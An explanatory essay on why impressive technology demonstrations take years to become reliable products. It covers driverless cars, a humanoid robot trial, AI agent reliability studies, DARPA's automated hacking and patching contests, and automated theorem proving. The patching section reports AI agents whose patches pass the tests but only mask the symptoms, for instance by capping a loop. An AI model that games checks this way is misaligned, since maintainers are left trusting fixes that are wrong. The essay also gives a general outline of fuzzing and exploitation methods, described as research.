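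Differences in reliability are also harder to detect as failures become rarer. A few attempts are usually enough to distinguish a system that works half the time from one that works 90% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

Progress in reliability can also be measured by halving time, the time developers take to halve the failure rate. Each added nine is a tenfold cut, or about 3.3 halvings. Going from one failure per 20 miles to one per 500,000, roughly the human rate of reported crashes, is a 25,000-fold cut, or 14.6 halvings. That takes almost 15 years at one halving a year, and under four years at one every three months.

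Two technologies could give equally impressive demonstrations on the same day and still reach the market a decade apart. Their failure rates at the time of the demonstration are also uncertain. A clean 60-mile run shows only that the car probably fails no more than once per 20 miles. If its real rate is already one failure per 2,000 miles, that rate has to halve only eight more times.

Fifteen years after the 2007 race is 2022, close to 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service. This isn't evidence that failure rates halved every year, because the example assumes both the starting rate and the pace of improvement.

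### A humanoid robot at 96%

The same arithmetic applies to one of the more striking robot results of 2026. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The headline result was a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot picking parts at Mercedes-Benz.

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the most detail. Apollo 2, a robot made by the Texas company Apptronik, worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line required and put them into sorted containers. Google DeepMind called the test a proof of concept and did not disclose how many trials there were, how long the task took or how fast the line moved.

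A success rate from a working factory is better evidence than a film of one good attempt, but it is hard to say how much better without knowing the number of trials. If a robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%.

The definition of an attempt matters even more. If an attempt was a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time. If an attempt was a whole container of ten, the robot's success rate per bracket was about 99.6%, so the same headline number would mean a tenth as many failures.

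Suppose the 96% applies to each bracket and a worker takes ten seconds to pick one. In 25 picks, the robot saves about four minutes of labour and makes one mistake on average. It is useful if a worker can spot and fix the mistake in thirty seconds, but it loses more time than it saves if a missing bracket stops the line for ten minutes. A commenter quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) said that on an assembly line the other 4% is what matters.

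Cutting the failure rate from 4% to 0.1% would mean halving it 5.3 times. That would take 16 months if it halved every three months, and more than five years if it halved once a year. Laboratory results suggest the faster pace. According to 智东西, the new model raised the success rate for taking a cup off a hook from 29% to 75%, for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. On the cup task, failures fell from 71% to 25%, which is about one and a half halvings.

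If the comparison was with the model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, that took four months. The July model still often failed at basic handling. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 68.4% for picking things up from a table and 45.7% from the floor.

None of this shows how fast failures will fall once the success rate is above 99%. By then, most of the remaining failures come from many different rare situations, and no one can fix them until they come up in a factory. Customers seem to be allowing for this. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

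### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the reliability of software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, separately from their accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline customer service desk, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

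Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random in 20% of calls and asked the models how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again under the same conditions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but several had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

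The confidence recent models expressed did match their average success rate more closely, and the newest models broke the rules of the customer service desk much less often. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at telling which answers were wrong, and users need to know this to decide what to check.

Whether this means reliability lags behind ability depends on how we define reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. To measure consistency, they take the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, double it, subtract one and square the result. A model that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does a model that fails all five. A model that succeeds on three scores 0.04.

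If a model's success rate on every task rose from 20% to 50%, its score would fall from 0.36 to zero, even though the model had become much more useful. In the ordinary sense of how often a system succeeds, higher accuracy makes a system more reliable. The study does establish that the remaining failures are about as hard to anticipate as before, a narrower finding that still matters for unattended use.

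The evidence is also thin in places. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the team ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, so better tools around the same models might give different results. The team grants that a capable enough model will be reliable, but only when its accuracy is near perfect, and the models tested were well short of that.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

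These calculations all treat failures as independent, with the same chance on every mile or step. Real failures cluster. A car may drive perfectly in dry weather and fail repeatedly in rain, which the 2007 race did not test. In the discussion where Jones questioned the fleet size, Lorenzo Strigini noted that the RAND inference assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its cars' software every few weeks has a new system each time, although most of the old evidence probably still applies.

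A system can also do better than the formula predicts if its errors cluster in a few jobs. If it fails at every step on 1% of jobs and at none on the rest, it gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of 100-step jobs, rather than 37%. Correcting mistakes helps too. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of those errors is effectively 99.9% reliable per step. So the 37% figure shows how small error rates can add up over long tasks, but it is a poor prediction for any particular system.

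The rule of three uses only the clean run, but developers usually have other evidence. GlobalSpec lists the methods that the RAND study suggested alongside road driving: simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot projects. A simulator can simulate a child behind a parked van ten thousand times in a night, but this helps only as far as the simulated child behaves like a real one. It also cannot include a situation that no one has thought of.

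The odds improve most when users can easily recognise a correct result, because the system can then try again. A system that succeeds 60% of the time will produce a good result within five attempts 99% of the time, giving the customer the same odds as the team filming the demonstration. Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why AI coding assistants spread widely despite their errors, since a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own.

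Waymo's remote staff are a similar backstop. A car can ask them for advice every 200 miles, but it would not be tolerable for it to crash that often, so the nines of reliability matter only for mistakes the car does not notice. Checking may also shorten the halving time. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, summarises a later interview in which Karpathy said that tasks with reliably checkable results improve fastest because they give clearer signals for training.

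An attacker needs only one success, so a tool far too unreliable for a taxi can still work for hacking. If it works on 1% of attempts, it has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 independent attempts. A harmful use can therefore follow its demonstration much sooner than a useful one, as long as failed attempts take few resources and don't alert the defender.

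## Why did the Cyber Grand Challenge change so little at first?

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge required each system to repair flawed programs and keep them running, as well as carry out break-ins. Attackers can tolerate failure, so automated hacking might have spread faster than driverless taxis, but defenders need repairs to work nearly every time.

### What the seven systems did

More than 100 American teams registered, and seven reached the final. The finalists ranged from two people at the University of Idaho to engineers from the defence contractor Raytheon. The programme had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM. In the final, each system ran on its own supercomputer on a stage in Las Vegas, with no link to the outside world except a robot that moved Blu-ray discs.

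DARPA gave every system the same compiled programs, without the source code that programmers write. Over about 95 rounds in a single day, the systems looked for flaws, attacked the copies their rivals were running and sent back repaired versions. DARPA's referee awarded points for attacks that worked against rivals' copies. It also checked whether each repaired program resisted attack, still did everything the original did, and avoided using much more time or memory (Brumley, *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, 2018).

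DARPA multiplied the rest of each team's score by availability, a measure of how well the team's programs kept working, so a bad repair could lose a team more points than the flaw it removed. Brumley's team found that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better to keep running the flawed original unless someone seemed to be attacking it. DARPA also gave each repaired program to the other teams, which could copy the repair or look for ways around it.

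Brumley's system, Mayhem, combined two ways of finding flaws. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that would send the program down each path. If a program crashes only when one 32-bit number in a file has a particular value, blind guessing would need about four billion tries to cover every value, but symbolic execution can often solve for it directly. Its weakness is that the number of paths can double at every yes-or-no branch, so thirty branches in a row can create a billion paths.

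Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found the other 33%, but the methods depended on each other more than those shares suggest. The symbolic executor often reached a promising part of a program first, and the fuzzer then found the flaw there.

The systems wrote 421 pieces of security software. One system found a variant of an old flaw in the Sendmail email program so hard to detect that researchers had published papers on why automatic tools missed it. Others found flaws that DARPA's designers had not meant to include. Mayhem had trouble keeping its programs available midway through but still won with 270,042 points, 3% ahead of the runner-up. Less than 11% separated first place from last.

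### Last place against people

The organisers of DEF CON's annual hacking contest, held in the same city over the next few days, invited the winner, Mayhem, to play against human teams. Mayhem came last of 15. Mike Walker, who managed the programme for DARPA, had said beforehand that any other finish would be shocking.

Mayhem was not far behind the team in fourteenth place, scoring 72,047 points to its 73,368. The winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also mentored, scored 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days. Once, the Carnegie Mellon players suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second. A machine looks only for the kinds of flaw its programmers have taught it to find, and Brumley thought people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing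 new kinds of attack.

Walker, who managed the challenge, did not expect its 2016 final to produce systems ready for practical use. In *Machine vs. Machine*, a 2015 conference abstract, he wrote that the first generation of automated systems would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend production networks. He compared them with the vehicles in DARPA's 2004 desert race, which were not ready for the highway either.

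### From DECREE to zlib

The contest programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA derived from Linux. Programs on DECREE could not use files, threads (strands of work that run at the same time), sockets (connections between programs) or signals (messages from the operating system). DARPA left these out so that teams could concentrate on analysing programs instead of modelling an operating system's quirks. This made testing very fast, but ordinary software relies on all of these features.

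Trail of Bits, a security company, ran into this problem almost immediately. Its system, Cyberdyne, had found the second-most bugs in the qualifying round and became the bug-finding part of Raytheon's entry in the final. In August 2016, the month of the final, Mozilla's fund for open-source security paid for Cyberdyne to audit zlib, a compression library used in a huge range of software. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) write that they believe this was the first paid automated security audit.

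The audit ran without people, but engineers first had to prepare the programs. They rebuilt Linux programs to run on DECREE instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux. This required a replacement for the C standard library that imitated the features missing from DECREE well enough to keep programs running. For example, clocks could not go backwards. For each target, the engineers then had to gather the source code of the program and its dependencies, change its build settings, disable troublesome features such as threading, and merge the result into one file.

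Finally, they wrote drivers, small programs that call a library's functions and pass them the inputs Cyberdyne generates. A complete program may need only one trivial driver, but a library like zlib needs many, and writing them takes a thorough understanding of how people use the library. The porting method also required source code, although DARPA had designed the contest around programs that came without it.

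Cyberdyne found no memory errors in the main functions of zlib, as Goodman and Dinaburg had expected for such a heavily used library. It ran 98.3% of the lines in one file where earlier zlib flaws had turned up, but only 44% of the file that does most of the compression. It ran none of a third file because no driver called it. The result is reassuring about the first file but provides little evidence about the other two. The audit still cost thousands of dollars less than a human one would have.

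Goodman and Dinaburg's account is some of the best evidence for why the contest led to so little at first. Cyberdyne could already search a program unaided for as long as it was left running. But it lacked a quick way to get ordinary software into a form it could search, and at the time each new target took hours of an engineer's time.

### What became of Mayhem

ForAllSecure, Brumley's company, faced the same problem as it turned Mayhem into a product. Brumley set aside its ability to attack and sold it as a tool for defenders. As a trial, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked the company to look for flaws in the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. Mayhem found one within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it.

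In Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* (2020), David Haynes, a security engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, said fuzzing was still uncommon in industry because most tools needed too much careful adaptation for each program. He said Mayhem was adaptable enough for Cloudflare to use routinely, and it had found a bug in the company's image-resizing software. But it still worked only on Linux programs. Ruoyu Wang, whose team came third in 2016, said that automatic tools could not help much with complex internet services, and that many of the hard problems were far from solved.

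ForAllSecure's five-year Pentagon contract of April 2020 followed more than three years of prototyping with the same military users, according to Eversden. The widely reported $45 million was a maximum, since ForAllSecure (2020) announced the contract as worth "up to" that amount. In November 2025 Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding bugs, bought ForAllSecure, by then renamed Mayhem Security. The company had 11 employees, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*, and had raised $36 million from investors since 2012.

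A staff of 11 suggests that Mayhem never became a standard tool across industry, but headcount is an imperfect measure. Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that buying Mayhem had nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion (*Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*). Bugcrowd had an incentive to say so, but it evidently thought the technology was worth more than Mayhem's size implied.

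### Fuzzing spread and automatic repair did not

Automated bug finding did spread after 2016, but mostly by another route. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Each project supplies instructions for building its software and a few test programs that pass inputs to it. Trail of Bits did much the same work by hand for zlib, but with OSS-Fuzz a project has to set this up only once, and the people doing it often already know the code. By 2026 the service covered more than 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

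The contest deserves only a little of the credit. Microsoft, Google and Adobe were already using fuzzing, and Shellphish, which came third, used an existing free fuzzer in its entry. The contest's influence is easier to see in research. Makowski (2019), one of the organisers, said in the talk *Behind CGC* that the contest's tools and data were still helping to advance the field three years later.

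Automatic repair was the more novel half of the contest. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, said in 2016 that the goal was to break out of the reactive cycle of patching. But ForAllSecure sold Mayhem as a way to find flaws, which people then fixed, as they did at the aircraft manufacturer. Ten years after the final, Chin and colleagues wrote that systems covering the whole process, from finding a flaw to checking its repair, were still uncommon.

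Few companies that turned down automatic repair have said why, so their reasons have to be inferred from indirect evidence. Lack of demand is a poor explanation, because people who maintain software have plenty of bug reports and too little time to act on them. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches. The curl project, which makes a tool for transferring data, closed its reward programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings.

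The form of the repairs probably mattered more. In 2016 the systems rewrote compiled programs. An open-source project recompiles its source code for every release, so a repair to the compiled version would disappear with the next update. Such repairs are most useful to people who run old software and can't get a new version from the supplier.

Trust was probably a bigger obstacle. DARPA had commissioned the contest software, so its referee could check whether a patched program still did everything it should. Most real software has only partial tests, and a maintainer who accepts a patch becomes responsible for whatever the tests miss. The best measurements of how often tests miss a bad patch come from DARPA's next contest.

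### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. The systems worked from the source code of real open-source software in C and Java, and could use language models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The organisers cut 42 teams to seven finalists and gave each $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which entered a new system called Buttercup.

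The final, in August 2025, lasted about 143 hours, and no one was allowed to intervene. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The most detailed account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the systems' code and the contest's records. *SoK* reports that preparing each project for the 2024 semi-final took significant engineering work, so the organisers switched to the OSS-Fuzz format for the final. By then, OSS-Fuzz had supplied much of what Trail of Bits lacked in 2016.

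The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones so that language models could not just recall the answer. Teams could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, but these values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. Inaccurate submissions also lowered a team's score for each project, which was multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team lost about 6% if half its submissions were wrong and 13% if six in ten were. That penalty is mild, given that a maintainer would probably stop reading reports from a source that was wrong more often than right.

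DARPA first reported that the final of its AI Cyber Challenge contained 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total to 63. The numbers found (54) and patched (43) did not change, so the correction raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, rather than of all 63. Teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

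The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and CyberScoop noted that the teams had patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams had patched 12. Fourteen of their 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or overflow its call stack. An attacker can usually use such flaws to crash a program but not to take control of it, so these bugs, though real, are mostly less serious than readers might assume from the word "vulnerability".

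### Time and cost per repair

Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA. It did not specify the starting point, which may have been the moment a system found the flaw. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average patch arrived about 24% of the way through the time allowed, or almost an hour and a half into a six-hour task and almost three hours into a twelve-hour one. All of these times are far shorter than the months that DARPA described as usual in 2016.

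DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task, without defining a task. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, the seven teams spent a total of about $355,500 on computing and language models. That is about $960 per team for each of the 53 projects, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams patched. The cost per flaw includes a good deal of duplicated work because the teams competed separately. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,300 and submitted 31 patches that the organisers accepted as accurate, or about $3,300 per patch.

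These figures exclude salaries for two years of development, but they are still low enough to be interesting, since DARPA notes that rewards for a single bug can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But finding bugs cheaply was not new. Brumley reported that Mayhem had found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each, in an analysis of 37,391 Debian Linux programs. Only 250 of the bugs gave an attacker control of a command line, and someone still had to fix the rest.

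### Was integration the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teams' techniques were good enough and that the hard part was combining them into a system that kept working for six days. Team Atlanta built much of its lead after close competitors' systems had stopped working. The table gives each team's result and the main problem that Zhang and colleagues identified.

| Team | Final score | Spending | Patches counted | Share accurate | Main problem |
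|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 37 | 83.8% | Did not work on one group of Java projects |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 24 | 79.2% | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 63 | 31.7% | No activity after the fourth phase, and the largest accuracy penalty |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 60 | 23.3% | Bursts of invalid patches |
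| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% | A configuration error |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 4 | 75.0% | A bug in the code that submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 3 | 33.3% | Crashed after running out of resources |

Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw before it crashed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63. They then gave two simple AI agents the input that triggered each flaw and asked for a patch. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, correctly patched 33 flaws, and a small agent specialised in security patches correctly patched 31. The researchers estimate that a system that had reliably applied such standard methods would have finished in the top three.

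Many of the finalists' failures were mundane. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, produced 47 test programs of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks or exhaust its memory. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems threw away correct answers if they checked them only once.

This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the standard methods had easier conditions than the contest systems. The fuzzer ran only on test programs that led to a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each, while a contest system might have to split its effort among more than 50 test programs. Deciding where to look is part of the ability that Brumley credited to human hackers in 2016, so some of what Zhang and colleagues call integration is arguably skill. Several of them also work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and a finding in favour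 of stable engineering reflects well on the winner.

The records support them on the scores, since two of the top three systems stopped halfway. Technique still mattered for the harder flaws. The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing alone missed, including 14 of the 23 in Java, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input the code expected.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

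Integration does not explain the errors in the patches themselves. For each patch from the two simple agents, Zhang and colleagues first checked automatically that the program still compiled, that the triggering input no longer caused a crash and that the project's own tests still passed. Two reviewers then examined each patch independently. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, 20 of Claude Code's 53 (37.7%) and 26 of the specialised agent's 57 (45.6%) were wrong.

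Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a loop never ended, an agent would often add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another introduced a memory leak.

These were single agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and the models of late 2026 would probably make fewer such mistakes. The contest systems did better in most cases, but the accuracy figures in the table are not directly comparable, because the organisers also marked redundant patches as inaccurate. The contest's referee judged patches only by running them against functional tests and every team's triggering inputs. A careful reviewer might have rejected some of the patches for the 43 flaws counted as patched.

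The review also cost more than the language models, which came to about $341 for the two agents, because it took two person-weeks of expert work. If maintainers must check every patch that carefully, cheaper patches save them little time. They could skip the check only if wrong patches were rare, and in this test more than a third were wrong.

### Uptake to 2026

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each team had built its own versions of the same supporting services, such as controls on language model spending. The systems were built to run in the contest's cloud environment, which DARPA had shut down. The parts of each system also depended so heavily on one another that a researcher could not combine one team's fuzzer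 with another team's patching tool. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage.

"Unusable" is a little strong, since three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Chin and colleagues, many of them also from Georgia Tech, were introducing a remedy, a framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems on an ordinary machine. But the framework's results also support their diagnosis. After they moved Atlantis to it, Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. OpenSSF, an open-source security group within the Linux Foundation, now hosts the framework and has formed a group to help maintainers adopt such systems.

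DARPA also set aside $1.4 million to pay finalists that found and fixed flaws in important software, up to $200,000 per team. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The 2025 systems reached widely used software much sooner than those of 2016, at least partly because they had competed on it. The prize money also gave teams a reason to work on this software, so the 83 flaws are weaker evidence of demand than spending by customers would be.

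Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, have been slower. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the system would work in their environment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Still others were interested but could not get permission, which he called the biggest limitation so far. Many also struggle to test any patch on customised equipment.

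Theori itself sells the technology, under the name Xint, to companies that want their products checked. So the handful of agreements measures one team's progress in one cautious sector, and even there the obstacles were mostly organisational. Nighswander was unimpressed by the excitement over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and said his field had been living in that world for a while.

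The teams had to change their systems for this work. In the contest, systems sent their results to a scoring program, but customers need reports that people can read. Trail of Bits is working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, a partnership that Cybersecurity Dive calls the biggest success so far with infrastructure. The company built an entirely new system for that project because medical device software usually comes compiled, without source code. DARPA had designed the 2016 contest around compiled programs, but language models are much worse at reading them than at reading source code.

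## Why did automated theorem proving stay a specialist tool for decades?

Most mathematicians ignored automated theorem proving until the 2020s, more than sixty years after the first demonstration, though chip designers adopted it in the 1990s. It should have spread sooner than driverless cars or machines that write software patches, because a simple program can check every step of a proof, so the prover itself doesn't have to be as reliable or as trusted.

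### From textbook logic to an open problem

The Logic Theorist of 1956 worked backwards from the formula it was trying to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem from which the formula would follow in one step, then tried to prove whatever was still missing. For one theorem it found a neater proof than Whitehead and Russell's. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote up the proof and listed the program as a co-author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper, reportedly because a new proof of an elementary theorem was of little interest.

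The theorems were also easier than they looked. All 52 belong to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", where a routine procedure can determine whether any formula is a theorem. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed such a procedure on an IBM 704, and it proved more than 200 of the treatise's theorems in under three minutes of computing. The 1956 result was therefore little evidence about the rest of mathematics, where no such procedure exists.

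In a talk published in 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and that a computer would be world chess champion.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours. The theorem was important, but the computer did only the routine checking. Many mathematicians disliked the result because nobody could read the whole proof or learn from it why four colours are enough. Doubts about the software lasted until 2005, when Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished checking the argument in Coq, a proof assistant.

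EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture came closer to fulfilling the forecast, though 28 years late, because the program found the argument itself. But the theorem itself came from a person, Herbert Robbins, who had posed it as a question. Few mathematicians outside algebra and logic needed the answer.

### Why search explodes, and why the Robbins problem didn't defeat it

Suppose that symbols multiply in the usual way, except that xy and yx may differ, and that anything multiplied by itself gives 1. Then xy always equals yx, and the proof is short. The rule applies to xy too, so (xy)(xy) = 1. Multiplying both sides by x on the left and y on the right turns the left side into (xx)(yx)(yy), which is yx, and the right side into xy.

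The proof depends on one substitution, replacing "anything" with xy. A program has no basis for trying xy before any other expression. If different bracketings count separately, x and y can form 2 expressions of one letter, 4 of two letters, 16 of three, 80 of four and almost 5 million of ten.

In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published a method that removed much of this guessing by calculating the most general substitution that makes two formulas match. The program still has to choose which formulas to combine. If it starts with five formulas and every ordered pair produces a new one, it has 30 after one round, 930 after two, 865,830 after three and about 750 billion after four. Real provers slow this growth by discarding duplicates and formulas that are too long, but a discarded long formula can be a step that the proof needs.

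The Robbins problem suited this kind of search unusually well because McCune could start from three axioms and aim for a short equation. The problem concerns an algebra with two operations, a sum and a "not", written n. Under the first two axioms, the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. The question was whether these axioms yield all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of ordinary logic. Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to find two elements satisfying one simple equation, such as c + d = c.

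He also built into EQP the rules that order and grouping don't matter in a sum, so the program treated all 1,680 ways of writing a sum of five different terms as one. The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory.

Few questions in mathematics look like this. Most rest on layers of definitions, and many proofs need an object that isn't in the question. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. Nothing in the theorem suggests this construction, and a program combining axioms would have to find it among a vast number of useless ones.

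### Chip makers had a clear target

Engineers had work for provers that didn't require such inventions. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes got divisions wrong. The chip used a table to divide, and a few entries were missing. Only about one in nine billion random divisions came out wrong, but Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

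Testing could never have ruled out every such error. Two 64-bit numbers form about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs, and a machine trying a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. A proof covers every pair at once, and in this case the property to prove was easy to state, because the international standard for computer arithmetic requires the result of a division to equal the exact quotient, rounded in a specified way.

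By 1996, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann had used the prover ACL2 to check the division routine of AMD's K5, a rival to Intel's chips. Intel built its own teams. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that Intel had replaced conventional simulation testing with formal verification for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions. The work took about twenty person-years, which cost far less than the $475 million charge Intel took for the Pentium's division bug.

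This success owed only a little to the line of work that began with the Logic Theorist. Because a circuit is finite, engineers could often check it with procedures that always reach an answer, as Wang had done with propositional logic, and reserve guided proof for arithmetic. Specialists ran the tools, but other people depended on the results, so this counts as deployment. It began within a few years of the bug.

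### What a formal proof cost mathematicians

In 1994, a group of researchers circulated the QED manifesto, which called for "a computer system that effectively represents all important mathematical knowledge and techniques", with a machine-checked proof of everything in it. They held two workshops, and then the project faded.

*The QED Manifesto Revisited* (2007), by the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, gives two reasons why automated theorem proving stayed a specialist tool. The first is that very few people worked on formal mathematics, because it had no compelling application. The second is that a formal proof looks like program source code and nothing like what mathematicians read and write.

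Formalising mathematics also took a lot of work. Wiedijk's rule of thumb was that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a week, because a textbook author can write that a claim "clearly" holds, but a formal proof must include each missing step. He estimated that formalising the standard undergraduate curriculum would take about 140 person-years, and a researcher could hardly begin on a modern theorem until much of that work was done.

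Flyspeck shows how much work it took to formalise a major proof, even for a mathematician with a strong reason to do it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 300 pages and a large amount of computer code. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales started Flyspeck in 2003 to formalise the whole argument, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. He and more than twenty collaborators finished in August 2014.

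Few mathematicians had Hales's reason to formalize a proof. A mathematician who publishes a wrong lemma usually just has to issue a correction, and experts tend to notice the mistakes that matter. Flyspeck also yielded no new theorem, and jobs and prizes in mathematics go mostly to people who prove new results.

The classification of finite simple groups was the most obvious candidate for a machine check. It lists the basic building blocks of every finite symmetry, and Scientific American put the full proof at some 15,000 pages, scattered across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. At Wiedijk's rate, formalising it would take one person about 300 years, and research papers are denser than textbooks. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented only the statement of the theorem in Lean, using an axiom to leave out the proofs. *Formalisation of the finite simple Conway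 groups in Lean*, a student thesis, formalised part of the argument for one of the groups and calls its work a tiny contribution to the much larger task.

### A shared library, then a machine that guesses well

Formalising proofs began to take less work when formalisers no longer had to start from scratch. In 2017 users of the proof assistant Lean began Mathlib, a shared library in which every definition has to work with all the others. By 2025 it held close to two million lines.

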